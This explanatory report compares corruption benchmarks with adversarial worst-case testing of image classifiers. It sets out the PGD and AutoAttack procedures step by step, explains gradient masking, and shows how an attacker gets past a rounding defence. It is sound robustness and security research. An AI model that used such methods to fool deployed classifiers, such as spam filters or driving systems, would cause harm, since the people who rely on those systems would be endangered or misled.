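# Realistic and Worst-Case Perturbations in Robustness Testing of Deployed AI Models

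## What do the two kinds of robustness test measure?

Robustness testing checks whether an AI model still answers correctly when its inputs change in ways that should not affect the answer. For example, a model should still recognize a stop sign in fog, and a typing error in a question usually should not change its answer. Engineers run these tests in two main ways. One is to apply changes that the system will meet in ordinary use, such as noise, blur or bad weather, and average the results. The other is to search, within some limit, for the change that does the most harm. The same model can score very well on one test and fail the other completely.

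Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which are models that assign each image to one category from a fixed list. A classifier uses the image's pixel values to compute a score for each category, then picks the category with the highest score. Developers train it on a large set of labelled examples and test it on others that they held back. The share of held-back examples it classifies correctly is its clean accuracy. A perturbation is a change to an input that leaves the correct answer the same, and a corruption is an everyday perturbation chosen without reference to the model.

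Clean accuracy is a poor guide to accuracy on perturbed inputs, because the held-back examples used to measure it normally come from the same source as the training examples. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of image classifiers, lists a standard network that gets 94.78% of unaltered images right on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. On corrupted versions of those images it gets 73.46%. The top model in the same corruption ranking has almost identical clean accuracy, 94.93%, but gets 92.17% on the corrupted images, so the clean figures alone would not reveal the difference. When the test instead searches for barely visible changes tailored to the standard network, that network gets no images right. Results are similar on ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 categories, where a standard network scores 76.52% on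 clean images, 38.12% on corrupted ones and zero on images with tailored changes.

### An average and a minimum

The two quantities stand side by side in a paper by Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. Let f be the classifier, x an image and y its correct label. Clean accuracy is P( f(x) = y ), the probability that f gives the right label for an image from the ordinary supply. Now take a set C of corruptions, where each corruption c turns an image x into an altered image c(x), and give each one a weight w(c) that reflects how often it occurs in the world. Corruption robustness is

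Σ w(c) · P( f(c(x)) = y ), summed over every c in C.

In words: find the accuracy under each corruption, then average, with the common corruptions counting for more. Adversarial robustness is

min P( f(x + δ) = y ), taken over every δ with ‖δ‖ₚ < b.

δ is a list of small amounts to add to the pixel values, ‖δ‖ₚ measures its overall size, and b is a small budget. The second formula gives the accuracy that remains after the change within this budget that lowers accuracy the most. It does not include frequency. The worst δ also depends on the model under test, whereas the set C is the same for every model.

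The second formula, read literally, adds the same δ to every image. Researchers usually mean a stricter test, in which each image gets its own worst perturbation. Croce and colleagues define robust accuracy this way, as the share of test images that a model classifies correctly under every perturbation in the allowed set. Accuracy on the stricter test is never higher than on the literal one.

### One bad change in a thousand

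Suppose a photograph can be changed in 1,000 equally likely ways, and a classifier errs on only one of them. Its average score on that photograph is 99.9%, but its worst-case score is zero. Over a million random changes, it will make about 1,000 errors, which might be tolerable in a photo album but not in a braking system. An attacker who can find the one bad change can cause an error every time.

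Each number leaves something out. If 500 of the 1,000 changes caused errors, the average would fall to 50% while the worst-case score stayed at zero, although the model would have become far worse in ordinary use. On a single image the worst-case score can only be pass or fail, and it becomes a percentage only across many images. Take 10,000 photographs, half of them with one bad change in a thousand and half with none. The average score is 99.95% and the robust accuracy is 50%. (Some measures fall between these two, among them probabilistic robustness, the probability that an answer stays correct when the perturbation comes at random from a stated distribution.)

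Random testing is also a slow way to find rare failures. If one change in 1,000 causes a failure, a tester who tries 100 changes at random, with repeats possible, has a 9.5% chance of finding it, and needs about 3,000 tries for a 95% chance. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. They therefore consider attacks useful even where nobody has a motive to attack, because if a powerful adversary cannot make the system misbehave, chance is unlikely to. This argument is sound for accidents within the set of changes the adversary can make, but the sets that image researchers normally use exclude many effects of weather.

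Real networks behave much like the example. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) trained several small networks to read handwritten digits and then distorted the training images. With pixel brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused one of these networks no errors, and noise at 0.3 caused only 5% errors. Smaller tailored changes, with an average size of 0.058, made it misread every image. Szegedy and colleagues called inputs deliberately constructed in this way to make a model err "adversarial examples", and described them as lying in low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image seldom hits.

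### What the attacker may do

A minimum is hard to interpret unless the allowed changes are stated. An attacker allowed to repaint the whole picture could turn a cat into a dog, and a classifier that then labelled it "dog" would be correct. Image research usually limits changes to a norm ball, the set of all inputs within a fixed numerical distance of a given input. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the distance is the largest change to any single pixel value. Croce and colleagues allow an ℓ∞ distance of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, so each colour value, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, can move up or down by at most eight steps. Under the ℓ2 norm, the distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an attacker can change a few values a lot or many values slightly. Their ℓ2 limit of 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, allows one colour value to move by half its range if the others stay fixed, or all 3,072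 values in the image to move by about 0.009 each.

Even a small ball contains too many images to test them all. With 17 settings for each of 3,072 colour values, the number of images in the ℓ∞ ball around one CIFAR-10 photograph has about 3,780 digits. Testers therefore use search algorithms, which can miss harmful changes, so the robust accuracy they report is an upper bound on the true figure.

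Carlini and colleagues concede much of the criticism of the norm ball, calling it highly limited and a poor match for real threats. They defend it because it is precise enough for others to check a claim against it, and because a model that fails inside the ball will almost certainly fail against attackers with more realistic freedoms. Passing is weaker evidence of robustness, since a rotation or a change of colour balance can leave an object recognisable and still fall far outside the ball. In some fields, the size of the change does not matter. Someone disguising malicious software can rewrite as much of it as they like, provided it still does its damage.

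The ball covers only the attacker's capabilities. A full threat model states which input changes are under consideration and describes any attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) already included all three parts in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a 2013 paper that went online in 2017. They tested detectors of malicious PDF files.

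- The attacker's goal was to make the detector pass a malicious file as harmless, preferably with high confidence, because a file that only just slips through is easy to stop with a small adjustment to the threshold.
- The attacker's capabilities depended on the file format. Adding content to a PDF was feasible and removing it was not, and the altered file had to stay within a maximum distance of the original.
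- The attacker's knowledge varied. In one scenario the attacker knew the trained detector completely. In the other the attacker knew only its type and the features it used, and had to train a substitute on similar data.

An attacker who will accept any wrong answer has an easier task than one who needs a particular one, so two robust accuracies for the same model can differ just because the testers counted different outcomes as a successful attack.

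*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sets out the standard terms for how much an attacker knows. White-box access means full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. Black-box access means little or no knowledge of the internals, though the attacker can often submit inputs and see the answers. Gray-box access is anything in between. In the example with 1,000 changes, a black-box attacker who tries changes at random without repeating any has a 1% chance of success with ten tries and is certain to succeed with 1,000. A white-box attacker can use the model's calculations to choose which changes to try.

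Carlini and colleagues advise testers to assume a white-box attacker, who knows everything about the model, even when the model is secret. Robustness against this attacker implies robustness against one who knows less, but not the reverse. The assumption is somewhat pessimistic. Vassilev and colleagues describe black-box attacks as the most practical, and a white-box score may overstate the danger to a system that outsiders can reach only through an interface that strictly limits queries.

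### The weights in a corruption test

A corruption test has no attacker, but it too depends on the set of changes, and also on how they are weighted. The 99.9% in the example was calculated with all 1,000 changes equally likely. Suppose the one harmful change is dense fog, and the camera is in a harbour where one picture in ten is foggy. The average for the same model and photograph then falls to 90%, while the worst-case score remains zero.

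Under Hendrycks and Dietterich's definition, the weights should approximate real-world frequencies, but their benchmark, ImageNet-C, does not include such frequencies. It applies 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity and weights every type equally in the final average, so snow counts as much as image compression. Croce and colleagues also average over types and severities. This is a sensible convention for comparing models, since no single set of frequencies would suit a harbour, a hospital and a phone. But because of the equal weighting, a corruption accuracy of 73% does not predict how often the model will be right in use. To predict that, the user needs an operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input occurs in use.

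Speech recognition shows how much average accuracy depends on the weights given to different noise levels. *Environmental Robustness*, by Droppo and Acero, reports results for a spoken-digit recogniser trained only on clean speech, which gets 99.62% of words right without noise. Noise is measured by the signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, where 20 is mild and 0 means the noise is as loud as the speech. As the ratio falls from 20 decibels to 0 in steps of five, accuracy drops from 94.58% to 85.21%, 66.01%, 38.39% and then 15.40%. The headline average is 58.25%, but it leaves out a sixth level at −5 decibels, where accuracy is 7.14%. Including that level would lower the average to roughly 50%. A user who made nine out of ten calls at 20 decibels and the tenth at 15 would see about 94% accuracy.

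The headline figure of 58.25% also depends on weighting three sets of recordings by the number of noise types in each, which is four, four and two. The five accuracies above give the sets equal weight, so they average to 59.92%. The gap of under two points is harmless here, but a reader who saw only the headline figure would have no reason to suspect that anyone had chosen a weighting.

### Where the two tests came from

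Testing in realistic noise was routine in speech recognition long before it was common for images. Varga and Steeneken (1993), in *Assessment for automatic speech recognition*, described NOISEX-92, a database for studying how added noise affects speech recognisers, with recordings that ranged from background chatter to factories and fighter jets. The later Aurora tests, including the digit task above, mixed speech with the sounds of places where people use telephones, such as streets, restaurants, airports and stations. Hirsch (2001), in *Experimental Framework for the Performance Evaluation of Speech Recognition Front-ends*, extended them to a vocabulary of 5,000 words. Worst-case testing began in computer security. Vassilev and colleagues trace early instances to theoretical work in 1988 and to attacks on spam filters in 2004, and credit Szegedy and colleagues and Biggio and colleagues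 with independently finding an effective search method in 2013. The result for image-recognising neural networks attracted many more researchers, and by mid-2024 the literature on attacking machine learning had grown by more than 11,000 papers in under four years. Theoretical work continues, as in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026). By 2019, worst-case testing so dominated image research that many papers used "robustness" to mean adversarial robustness alone, as Hendrycks and Dietterich observed. Speech researchers still gave most of their attention to street noise, chatter and wind.

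## How are tests with realistic corruptions built and scored?

Engineers test speech recognisers in street noise because streets are noisy, and image models should be tested on degraded pictures for the same reason. Even without an attacker, light fades, hands shake, lenses collect dirt, and software compresses the picture before a model receives it. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite a 2017 experiment in which other researchers made Google's commercial image-recognition service fail by adding impulse noise, which is scattered wrong-coloured pixels of the kind that bit errors can cause.

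These tests also take little computation. The tester alters the images once, runs each model on them and counts the mistakes. Finding the exact worst case is far harder. According to Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, it requires solving an NP-hard problem, one with no known efficient general solution, for every test image. The hard part of testing with corruptions is deciding which ones to include, how strong to make them and how to combine the results.

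### What ImageNet-C contains

Hendrycks and Dietterich's ImageNet-C is the usual starting point. They wrote programs that apply its 15 types of corruption to the validation images of ImageNet. The types fall into four groups:

- Noise: Gaussian noise, which appears in low light; shot noise, which comes from the discrete nature of light; and impulse noise.
- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion, and the zoom blur of a camera moving quickly towards an object.
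- Weather: snow, frost on a lens or window, fog, and changes in brightness.
- Digital: changes in contrast, elastic stretching of small regions, pixelation, and JPEG compression.

Each of the 15 corruption types has five severities, so every photograph has 75 altered versions. The mildest are barely noticeable, and the strongest nearly destroy the picture. Where possible, the programs that apply the corruptions add random variation, so the fog, for example, differs from image to image.

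Developers should not train on the ImageNet-C images. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage, but do not forbid, training on the same types of corruption, and they ask anyone who does it to say so. The benchmark is meant to measure how well a model handles corruptions it was not trained on, and earlier work had found that training on one kind of blur does not prepare a network for other kinds. A model trained on all 15 types would therefore look more robust than it is. Developers who need corruptions for tuning can use four extra ones, one per group: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the lens) and altered colour saturation.

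### From error rates to a score

Some corruptions are harder than others, and fog usually hides an object more than a change of brightness does. To put them on a common scale, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide each model's errors by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. Let E(f, s, c) be the share of images that classifier f gets wrong under corruption c at severity s. The corruption error is

CE(f, c) = Σ E(f, s, c) / Σ E(AlexNet, s, c), with both sums over s = 1 to 5.

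A model's score on each corruption is its error as a percentage of AlexNet's, so AlexNet always scores 100. The mean corruption error is the average of the 15 scores, and lower is better.

Many later studies use ResNet-50, a network from 2015, as their baseline. Under Gaussian noise, AlexNet gets 88.6% of images wrong, averaged over the five severities. ResNet-50 has a corruption error of 80, so it gets about 71% wrong. Under brightness changes, AlexNet gets 56.5% wrong and ResNet-50 has a corruption error of 57, so it gets about 32% wrong. ResNet-50's mean corruption error over all 15 types is 76.7.

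That number is not an error rate, though it is easy to misread as one. When each of the 15 scores is converted back to an error rate, the results show that ResNet-50 gets about 61% of the corrupted images wrong and AlexNet about 79%.

By this measure the field had made steady progress. But ResNet-50 is also much better on clean images, with an error of 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%, and some of its advantage on corrupted images is just that head start. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore define a relative corruption error, which subtracts the clean error first:

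Relative CE(f, c) = Σ [E(f, s, c) − E(f, clean)] / Σ [E(AlexNet, s, c) − E(AlexNet, clean)].

Under Gaussian noise, ResNet-50's error rises by about 47 points, from 23.9% to 71%. AlexNet's rises by 45, from 43.5% to 88.6%. The ratio is 1.04, so on this measure the newer network is slightly worse. The same thing happens across the benchmark:

| Network | Clean error (%) | Mean corruption error | Relative mean corruption error |
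|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 |

Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness itself barely changed between AlexNet and ResNet. Better networks made fewer mistakes on corrupted images mainly because they made fewer mistakes on all images. The same paper reports an exception in the last row, where ResNeXt-101, a larger and more redundant design, improved on both measures.

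A classifier can get a perfect relative score by being equally inaccurate on clean and corrupted images. One that labels every image "goldfish" gets 99.9% of ImageNet wrong in both cases, so its relative corruption error is zero, while its ordinary mean corruption error is about 129. Reports should therefore always give the clean error alongside the relative score. Someone choosing a model for use will mostly care about total mistakes, and the plain corrupted error rate measures those better than either ratio. The relative score has a narrower use in showing how far a good clean result will hold up when conditions get worse.

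### Stability from frame to frame

Hendrycks and Dietterich's second benchmark, ImageNet-P, tests whether a model keeps giving the same answer as an image changes slightly. Each photograph becomes a sequence of more than 30 frames, in which it might slide sideways one pixel at a time or gradually brighten. The flip probability is the share of adjacent frames on which the model's answer changes. (For noise, where the frames have no natural order, the comparison is with the clean image.)

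ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, had a flip probability of 15.6% on sequences that gradually rescale the picture in steps not chosen by an attacker. Over 30 steps, that means its prediction changed between four and five times on average, even though the object barely changed.

The measure does not account for whether the answer is right, so a model that keeps giving the same wrong answer gets a perfect score. It also ranks models differently from ImageNet-C. For example, VGG-19's predictions flip less often than ResNet-18's on average, although VGG-19 makes more mistakes on corrupted images.

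### Which corruptions, and how many of each

ImageNet-C's equally weighted average covers a wide range of results. ResNet-50's 61% error combines about 32% under brightness changes with 77% under impulse noise.

The list itself also acts as a set of weights. Three of the 15 types are noise and four are blur. If a model that resists one kind of noise tends to resist the others, the benchmark is counting much the same ability three times. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, worked out a way to measure this. They train three copies of a network: one on clean images only, one with corruption 1 added to its training images, and one with corruption 2. Call these N, N₁ and N₂, and let R₁ and R₂ be a network's accuracy under each corruption divided by its clean accuracy. The overlap is

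½ · { [R₂(N₁) − R₂(N)] / [R₂(N₂) − R₂(N)] + [R₁(N₂) − R₁(N)] / [R₁(N₁) − R₁(N)] },

with negative results set to zero. Each fraction is the share of the benefit of practising on a corruption that a network gets by practising on the other one instead. Suppose that training on motion blur raises a network's motion-blur score from 0.4 to 0.9, and training on defocus blur raises it to 0.7. Defocus training then delivers 60% of the benefit. If the figure in the other direction is 40%, the overlap is 0.5.

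Laugros and colleagues found large overlaps among the noises, and more broadly among the corruptions that damage fine texture. They then split ImageNet-C into one group with the noises, blurs and pixelation (eight types) and another with the remaining seven types. Four models known for corruption robustness had improved much more on the first group. The best of them, DeepAugment, beat a standard ResNet-50 by 22 points of corruption error on the first group and 10 on the second. Another of the four, ANT, improved by 21 and 5 points. Laugros and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark's imbalance, since developers had used it to judge their progress. That is plausible, though noise and blur may also be easier to train away.

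They also looked for everyday corruptions that don't overlap with any of ImageNet-C's 15, and found two. One paints a single-shade border around the picture, and the other covers a square patch. Three of the four "robust" models did worse on both than the standard network. DeepAugment's corruption error was 60 on the border and 72 on the patch, against 53 and 63 for the standard network. Partly blocked views are common, and a good ImageNet-C score does not show that a model handles them.

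Laugros and colleagues suggest adding a corruption to a benchmark only if it overlaps with none already there. Hasan and Peng (2026) instead kept two overlapping corruptions in *CrowdCC*, which tests 26 models that count people in photographs of crowds, using 23 corruptions at three severities. They checked all 253 pairs of corruptions to see whether the same models did well on both. Only lens flare and haze had a rank correlation above 0.9, at 0.944. They kept both because haze is in the air and flare is inside the lens, so an engineer would fix them differently.

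Hasan and Peng are right that keeping the pair helps with diagnosis, but the pair still counts twice if the scores are combined into a single average. Publishing the score for each corruption alongside the average would satisfy both sides, since readers could then apply their own weights.

### How severe is severity 3?

The five severity levels are settings in separate programs, not a common scale. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each setting changes a picture. One of its measures is LPIPS, which uses a neural network to estimate how different two images look. A higher number means a bigger difference.

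By this measure, the mildest Gaussian noise (0.329) changes an image about as much as the most severe pixelation (0.340). For some corruptions, the score falls as the severity level rises. Elastic stretching, for example, scores 0.424 at level 1 and 0.207 at level 3. Different measures also rank corruptions differently. The lightest fog is a bigger change than level-3 Gaussian noise in a pixel-by-pixel comparison, but a much smaller one on LPIPS. Becker and colleagues therefore offer these numbers as descriptions of the images and do not claim that a larger number means a harder task for a model.

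Hasan and Peng tried to give their corruption levels physical meaning from the start. They controlled H.264 video compression through the encoder's own quality setting. They scaled motion blur to the typical distance between neighbouring heads, with the strongest blur a quarter of that distance, or about 4 pixels in one photo collection and 9 in another. For rain and snow, they measured properties such as contrast and brightness in real bad-weather photographs and kept the simulated versions between the 10th and 90th percentiles of those measurements.

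Some corruptions change the right answer. A railing across the picture hides part of the crowd, and a model should not lose marks for leaving out people who are hidden. Seven of Hasan and Peng's 23 corruptions remove heads from view, typically about 9% of them, and Hasan and Peng correct the count each time. Becker and colleagues, who tested object detectors, did not move the labels when they stretched their images, and they warn that some of the measured loss comes from labels that no longer line up.

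The choice of severity levels still strongly affects the results. Blurring the distant part of the crowd was the most damaging corruption in CrowdCC, roughly doubling the counting error on average. It raised the error by 18% at the light setting and by 182% at the high setting. A benchmark with only light settings would have made the same models look much more robust.

Testers can also easily overlook the choice of which version of a model to test. Developers often store a model's numbers at lower precision so that it will run on a small device. Hasan and Peng found that 8-bit versions handled corruption somewhat differently from full-precision ones, sometimes better and sometimes worse. On two of their four photo collections, the model with the lowest error on corrupted images at full precision was no longer the best at 8 bits.

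### An accident of file format

Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the ImageNet-C images as lightly compressed JPEGs, which keeps the download manageable. They noted that a noisy image would therefore have slight compression as well as noise. Ford and colleagues tested the effect of this compression on an Inception v3 network they had trained on images with added Gaussian noise. The network got 57% of images right when they added the strongest Gaussian noise in memory and skipped the compression, but 10% on the released files with nominally the same noise. People can hardly see the difference between the two versions, but in one example the network's answer changed from "space shuttle", with 99% confidence, to "submarine".

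The compression also changed the measured benefit of training with noise. Averaged over the five severities of Gaussian noise, the noise-trained network beat an ordinary one by 27 points in memory (67.5% against 40.3%) but by under 4 points on the released files (40.3% against 36.6%). Under the mildest fog and the mildest contrast change, the ordinary network was ahead in memory but behind on the released files.

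It isn't clear which version is the right test. Phones and web pages compress their pictures, so the released files may be closer to ordinary use. But comparing a score on images corrupted in memory with a score on the released files is meaningless, and a reader of two papers may have no way of knowing that the scores come from different versions. The network had learned to cope with one exact kind of noise, and a change that a person would barely notice undid most of the benefit.

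### Where newer models stand

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 vision models on six categories of altered image: random colour changes, two kinds of geometric pattern laid over the image, objects pasted onto new backgrounds, ImageNet-C, and a collection of paintings, sketches and other renditions. Their failure rate is the share of images that a model gets right when clean and wrong when altered. DINOv2-G, a large model trained on 142 million curated, unlabelled images, had the lowest overall rate at 10.3%, compared with close to 50% for the older ResNet-50.

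The 10.3% is an average over the six categories, not DINOv2-G's ImageNet-C result. Zimmerli and colleagues give ImageNet-C figures for a few other models. EVA02-L-14, one of the better ones, lost 5.4% of its correct answers at the lowest severity and 29.6% at the highest, with an average of about 15%. Hendrycks and Dietterich's figures imply that ResNet-50 loses roughly half of its correct answers. The two tests differ slightly, because Zimmerli and colleagues include the four spare corruptions, but this is far too small a difference to explain the gap. Severe corruptions are still a problem even for EVA02-L-14.

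Across the 36 models that Zimmerli and colleagues compared, having ten times more training images was associated with a failure rate 3.2 points lower, and having ten times more parameters with one 13.4 points lower. Because large models are usually trained on large datasets, the researchers also fitted both factors together. The association with data then shrank to about half a point, while the association with size was still 12.5 points. The models also differ in many other ways, so these comparisons are weak evidence about what would happen if a developer enlarged one. Data curation seems to matter too, since the SigLIP models only came close to matching DINOv2-G despite having about 155 times as many training images.

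Zimmerli and colleagues applied the same fixed list of alterations to every model and did not search for any particular model's weak points. In this report's terms, these are mostly corruption tests, although the researchers call all six categories "attacks" and use "adversarial robustness" in their title. The 10.3% for DINOv2-G therefore does not measure how it would perform against someone trying to fool it. A model's failure rate under one alteration can also be much higher than its average. EVA02-L-14 failed on 18.5% of images overall and on 69.8% under the strongest pattern of circles.

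### Tying corruptions to causes

ImageNet-C groups some corruptions by how the picture looks, such as "blur", and others by where the problem came from, such as "weather". Becker and colleagues give each corruption one label for its cause and another for its visible effect. The four causes are the environment, the sensor and optics, the camera's processing software, and faults in transmission or the wider system. The word "causal" in their title refers only to these origins, and they did not run experiments on cause and effect.

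This distinction is useful for blur, for example, which can come from a badly focused lens, a moving camera or excessive software smoothing. Focus blur varies with distance, motion blur has a direction, and software smoothing is often uniform, so a detector that handles one may fail on another. Becker and colleagues used this distinction to label 59 corruptions from three existing collections and tested object detectors on them. The collection modelled on real camera and system faults produced abrupt failures that the conventional corruptions did not represent well.

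*DRIVE-C* (Aher, 2026) applies a similar idea to driving. Aher filmed through the windscreen of a car in Michigan, chose ten clips of about four seconds each, and applied 12 weather, optical and sensor corruptions to each clip at five severities, producing 600 altered clips. The corruptions take account of the car's movement, for instance by blurring along the direction of travel. Every altered frame lines up exactly with a clean one.

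Papers don't always agree on which family a corruption belongs to. Aher classifies glare as weather, while Hasan and Peng classify lens flare as optics. Low light counts as an optical problem in DRIVE-C and a sensor problem in CrowdCC. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that such assignments are partly a convention.

DRIVE-C also gives each clip a "sensor health" score, which falls steadily as severity rises. Because the score is calculated from the severity setting, this decline is almost guaranteed, though Aher presents it as a sign that the score works. The footage covers only two days and includes no real snow or rain. Like the other benchmarks here, DRIVE-C doesn't establish whether performance under simulated corruptions predicts performance under real ones. Because the clips have no object labels, a tester can see whether adding fog changes a detector's output, but not whether the original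 output was correct.

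## How does a search for the worst case work, and when can its result be trusted?

Carlini and colleagues give three reasons for measuring the worst case. The first is security, since someone may gain from making a system fail, for instance by getting spam past a filter. The second is that a search for the worst case can expose accidental failures too rare for random testing to find. The third is that it measures how far machine vision still is from human vision. A classifier that beats people on ordinary photographs can fall to the level of random guessing after changes that a person barely notices.

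Someone protecting a spam filter from outsiders who can't see the model will test it differently from someone studying the limits of a driving system, but both need to estimate the worst case. For a neural network, that usually requires a search.

### Following the gradient

The standard search method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry and colleagues popularised in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). PGD needs a measure of how wrong the model is, called the loss. For a classifier, this is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct category. The loss is 0.01 when that probability is 99% and 4.6 when it is 1%.

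The gradient of the loss gives, for every colour value in the image, the direction that raises the loss and how steeply it does so. Developers use the same kind of calculation to train a network, but they adjust the network's internal numbers to lower the loss. An attacker leaves the network alone and adjusts the image to raise it. In the notation of Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, each step is

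xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(xₜ), y)) ).

Here xₜ is the image after t steps, L is the loss, ∇ₓ is the gradient with respect to the image, and α is the step size. The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry, up or down, and Π is the projection, which brings the image back into the allowed ball. The search goes like this:

1. Start from a random point in the ball around the original image.
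2. Compute the gradient.
3. Move every colour value by α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull any value that has left the ball back to its edge, and keep all values between 0 and 255.
5. Repeat from step 2 a fixed number of times, then start again from other random points.

A pixel with an original value of 100 and a limit of 8 can range from 92 to 108. Durgule sets the step size at a quarter of the limit, or 2. If the random start is 103 and the gradient keeps pointing up, the pixel moves to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection pulls back to 108. The next step takes it to 110, and the projection returns it to 108. It stays there unless changes elsewhere in the image reverse its effect on the loss, in which case the next step takes it down to 106.

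Such small changes do so much damage because they all push the score in the same direction. Suppose that each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image shifts a category's score by 0.01 for every brightness level it moves. Moving all the values eight levels in the harmful direction shifts the score by about 246. If the attacker chose each direction at random, most of the effects would cancel, and the score would typically shift by about 4.4. Real networks are not this simple, which is why PGD recomputes the gradient after every step, but the same kind of cancellation can make random noise much milder than a tailored change of the same size.

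A faster method, the fast gradient sign attack, takes a single large step. Carlini and colleagues warn against using it as the only test, because its inventors meant it to show how nearly linear neural networks are, and many defences stop it almost perfectly but fail against other attacks.

Durgule runs PGD for 20 steps from three random starts and counts an image as a failure if any of the three succeeds. Testers should combine different attacks in the same way, image by image. If one attack fools a model on half the images and another fools it on the other half, each alone gives a robust accuracy of 50%, but the true figure is zero.

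The same search also provides the most successful defence, adversarial training. Developers choose the network's internal numbers θ to solve

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ in the ball of L(f(x + δ), y) ].

In adversarial training, developers run a short PGD attack on each batch of training images and then train the network on the altered versions. With a three-step attack, each training update needs about four gradient computations instead of one.

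### What AutoAttack adds

PGD has several settings, and a tester who picks a poor step size or stops too early will get a flattering result. In 2020 Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published AutoAttack, which removes most of these choices. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, list the four attacks that it runs in sequence:

- A version of PGD that sets its own step size, using the cross-entropy loss. When progress stalls, it halves the step and resumes from the best point so far.
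- The same method with a different loss, the difference-of-logits ratio, based on the gaps between the model's raw scores.
- Fast Adaptive Boundary, which looks for the smallest change that moves the image into another category.
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients. It tries random square-shaped changes and keeps the ones that help.

The variety is useful because a network can block one method by accident. Suppose a developer multiplies all of a network's scores by 1,000. Every answer stays the same, but the probability of the chosen category rounds to exactly 1, and the computed gradient of the cross-entropy loss is zero wherever the answer is correct. PGD then has no direction to follow, so the network looks robust although its weaknesses are unchanged. Researchers call this gradient masking. The second attack still works because it uses a ratio of score gaps, which the multiplication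 doesn't change.

The amount of computation depends on the model, because AutoAttack stops searching for changes to an image once it finds a harmful one. Under the ℓ∞ norm, Scionis and colleagues recorded a range from 192 passes through the network, for a model with no robust accuracy, to 6,691, for one of the most robust.

### Upper and lower bounds

A successful attack proves that the model fails on that image, since anyone can check that the change is within the limit and that the answer is wrong. A failed attack doesn't prove that the model is robust on that image, because another attack might succeed. Attacks therefore give only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a better attack can only lower that bound.

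A lower bound on robust accuracy requires certification, a proof that no change within the limit can alter the model's answer. The bound is the share of test images that the model gets right with such a proof. RobustBench has one entry with both bounds, a small five-layer network for CIFAR-10. Its accuracy is 32.64% under attack and 32.24% with proof, so only about 40 of the 10,000 test images are in doubt. The tradeoff is a clean accuracy of only 44.73%. The leading model on the same list has 73.71% accuracy under attack but no proven figure, so its true robust accuracy could be lower by an unknown amount.

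Proving properties of an arbitrary network is very slow and, according to Carlini and colleagues, often intractable even for networks of modest size. Most of the methods they review work only on networks designed for such proofs.

Randomized smoothing avoids the problem by building a new classifier around the network. The developer makes many copies of the image, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, runs the network on all of them and takes the most common answer. If a share p of all such noisy copies would give that answer, and p is more than half, then no change with an ℓ2 size below

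R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and it turns 0.9 into 1.28 and 0.99 into 2.33. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the guarantee extends to a distance of 0.58, which is beyond RobustBench's ℓ2 limit of 0.5. With p = 0.9 it extends only to 0.32.

The formula works because altering the image only moves the centre of the cloud of noisy copies. Two clouds with nearby centres mostly overlap, so the share of votes can change only by a limited amount. The worst case for the defender is a flat boundary between two categories, at right angles to the direction in which the image is altered. R is the size of the alteration that would tie the vote in that case.

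The guarantee applies to the voting system, not to the network inside it, which must also work on noisy inputs. Since the developer can only estimate p from a sample, the guarantee holds with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%. Each answer can take thousands of runs. The guarantee covers only the stability of an answer, so it can apply to a wrong answer too.

Carlini and colleagues raise another limitation of proofs in general, which is that they usually cover only a specific set of test images. Smoothing partly avoids this limitation because a user can compute a new certificate for each new image, though each certificate requires another round of votes.

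### Defences that failed

Most defences have no proof of robustness, and many published ones turned out to be ineffective. In the best-known investigation, Athalye and colleagues (2018) re-examined defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Carlini and colleagues, who include Athalye, report that rebuilding the defences took the investigators five times as long as evaluating their security.

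Defences often hid the gradient while leaving the model vulnerable to the same harmful changes. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2018) distinguishes defences that included a step with no usable gradient from those that added randomness to mislead the attacker's estimate of the gradient.

Rounding is a simple example of a step with no usable gradient. Suppose a defence rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 16 before classification. Pixels at 100 and 101 both become 96, so the gradient is zero and PGD stops. But a pixel at 105 becomes 112, so an attacker who can change each value by up to 8 can still raise the pixel from 100 to 105, which changes the value the network receives by 16.

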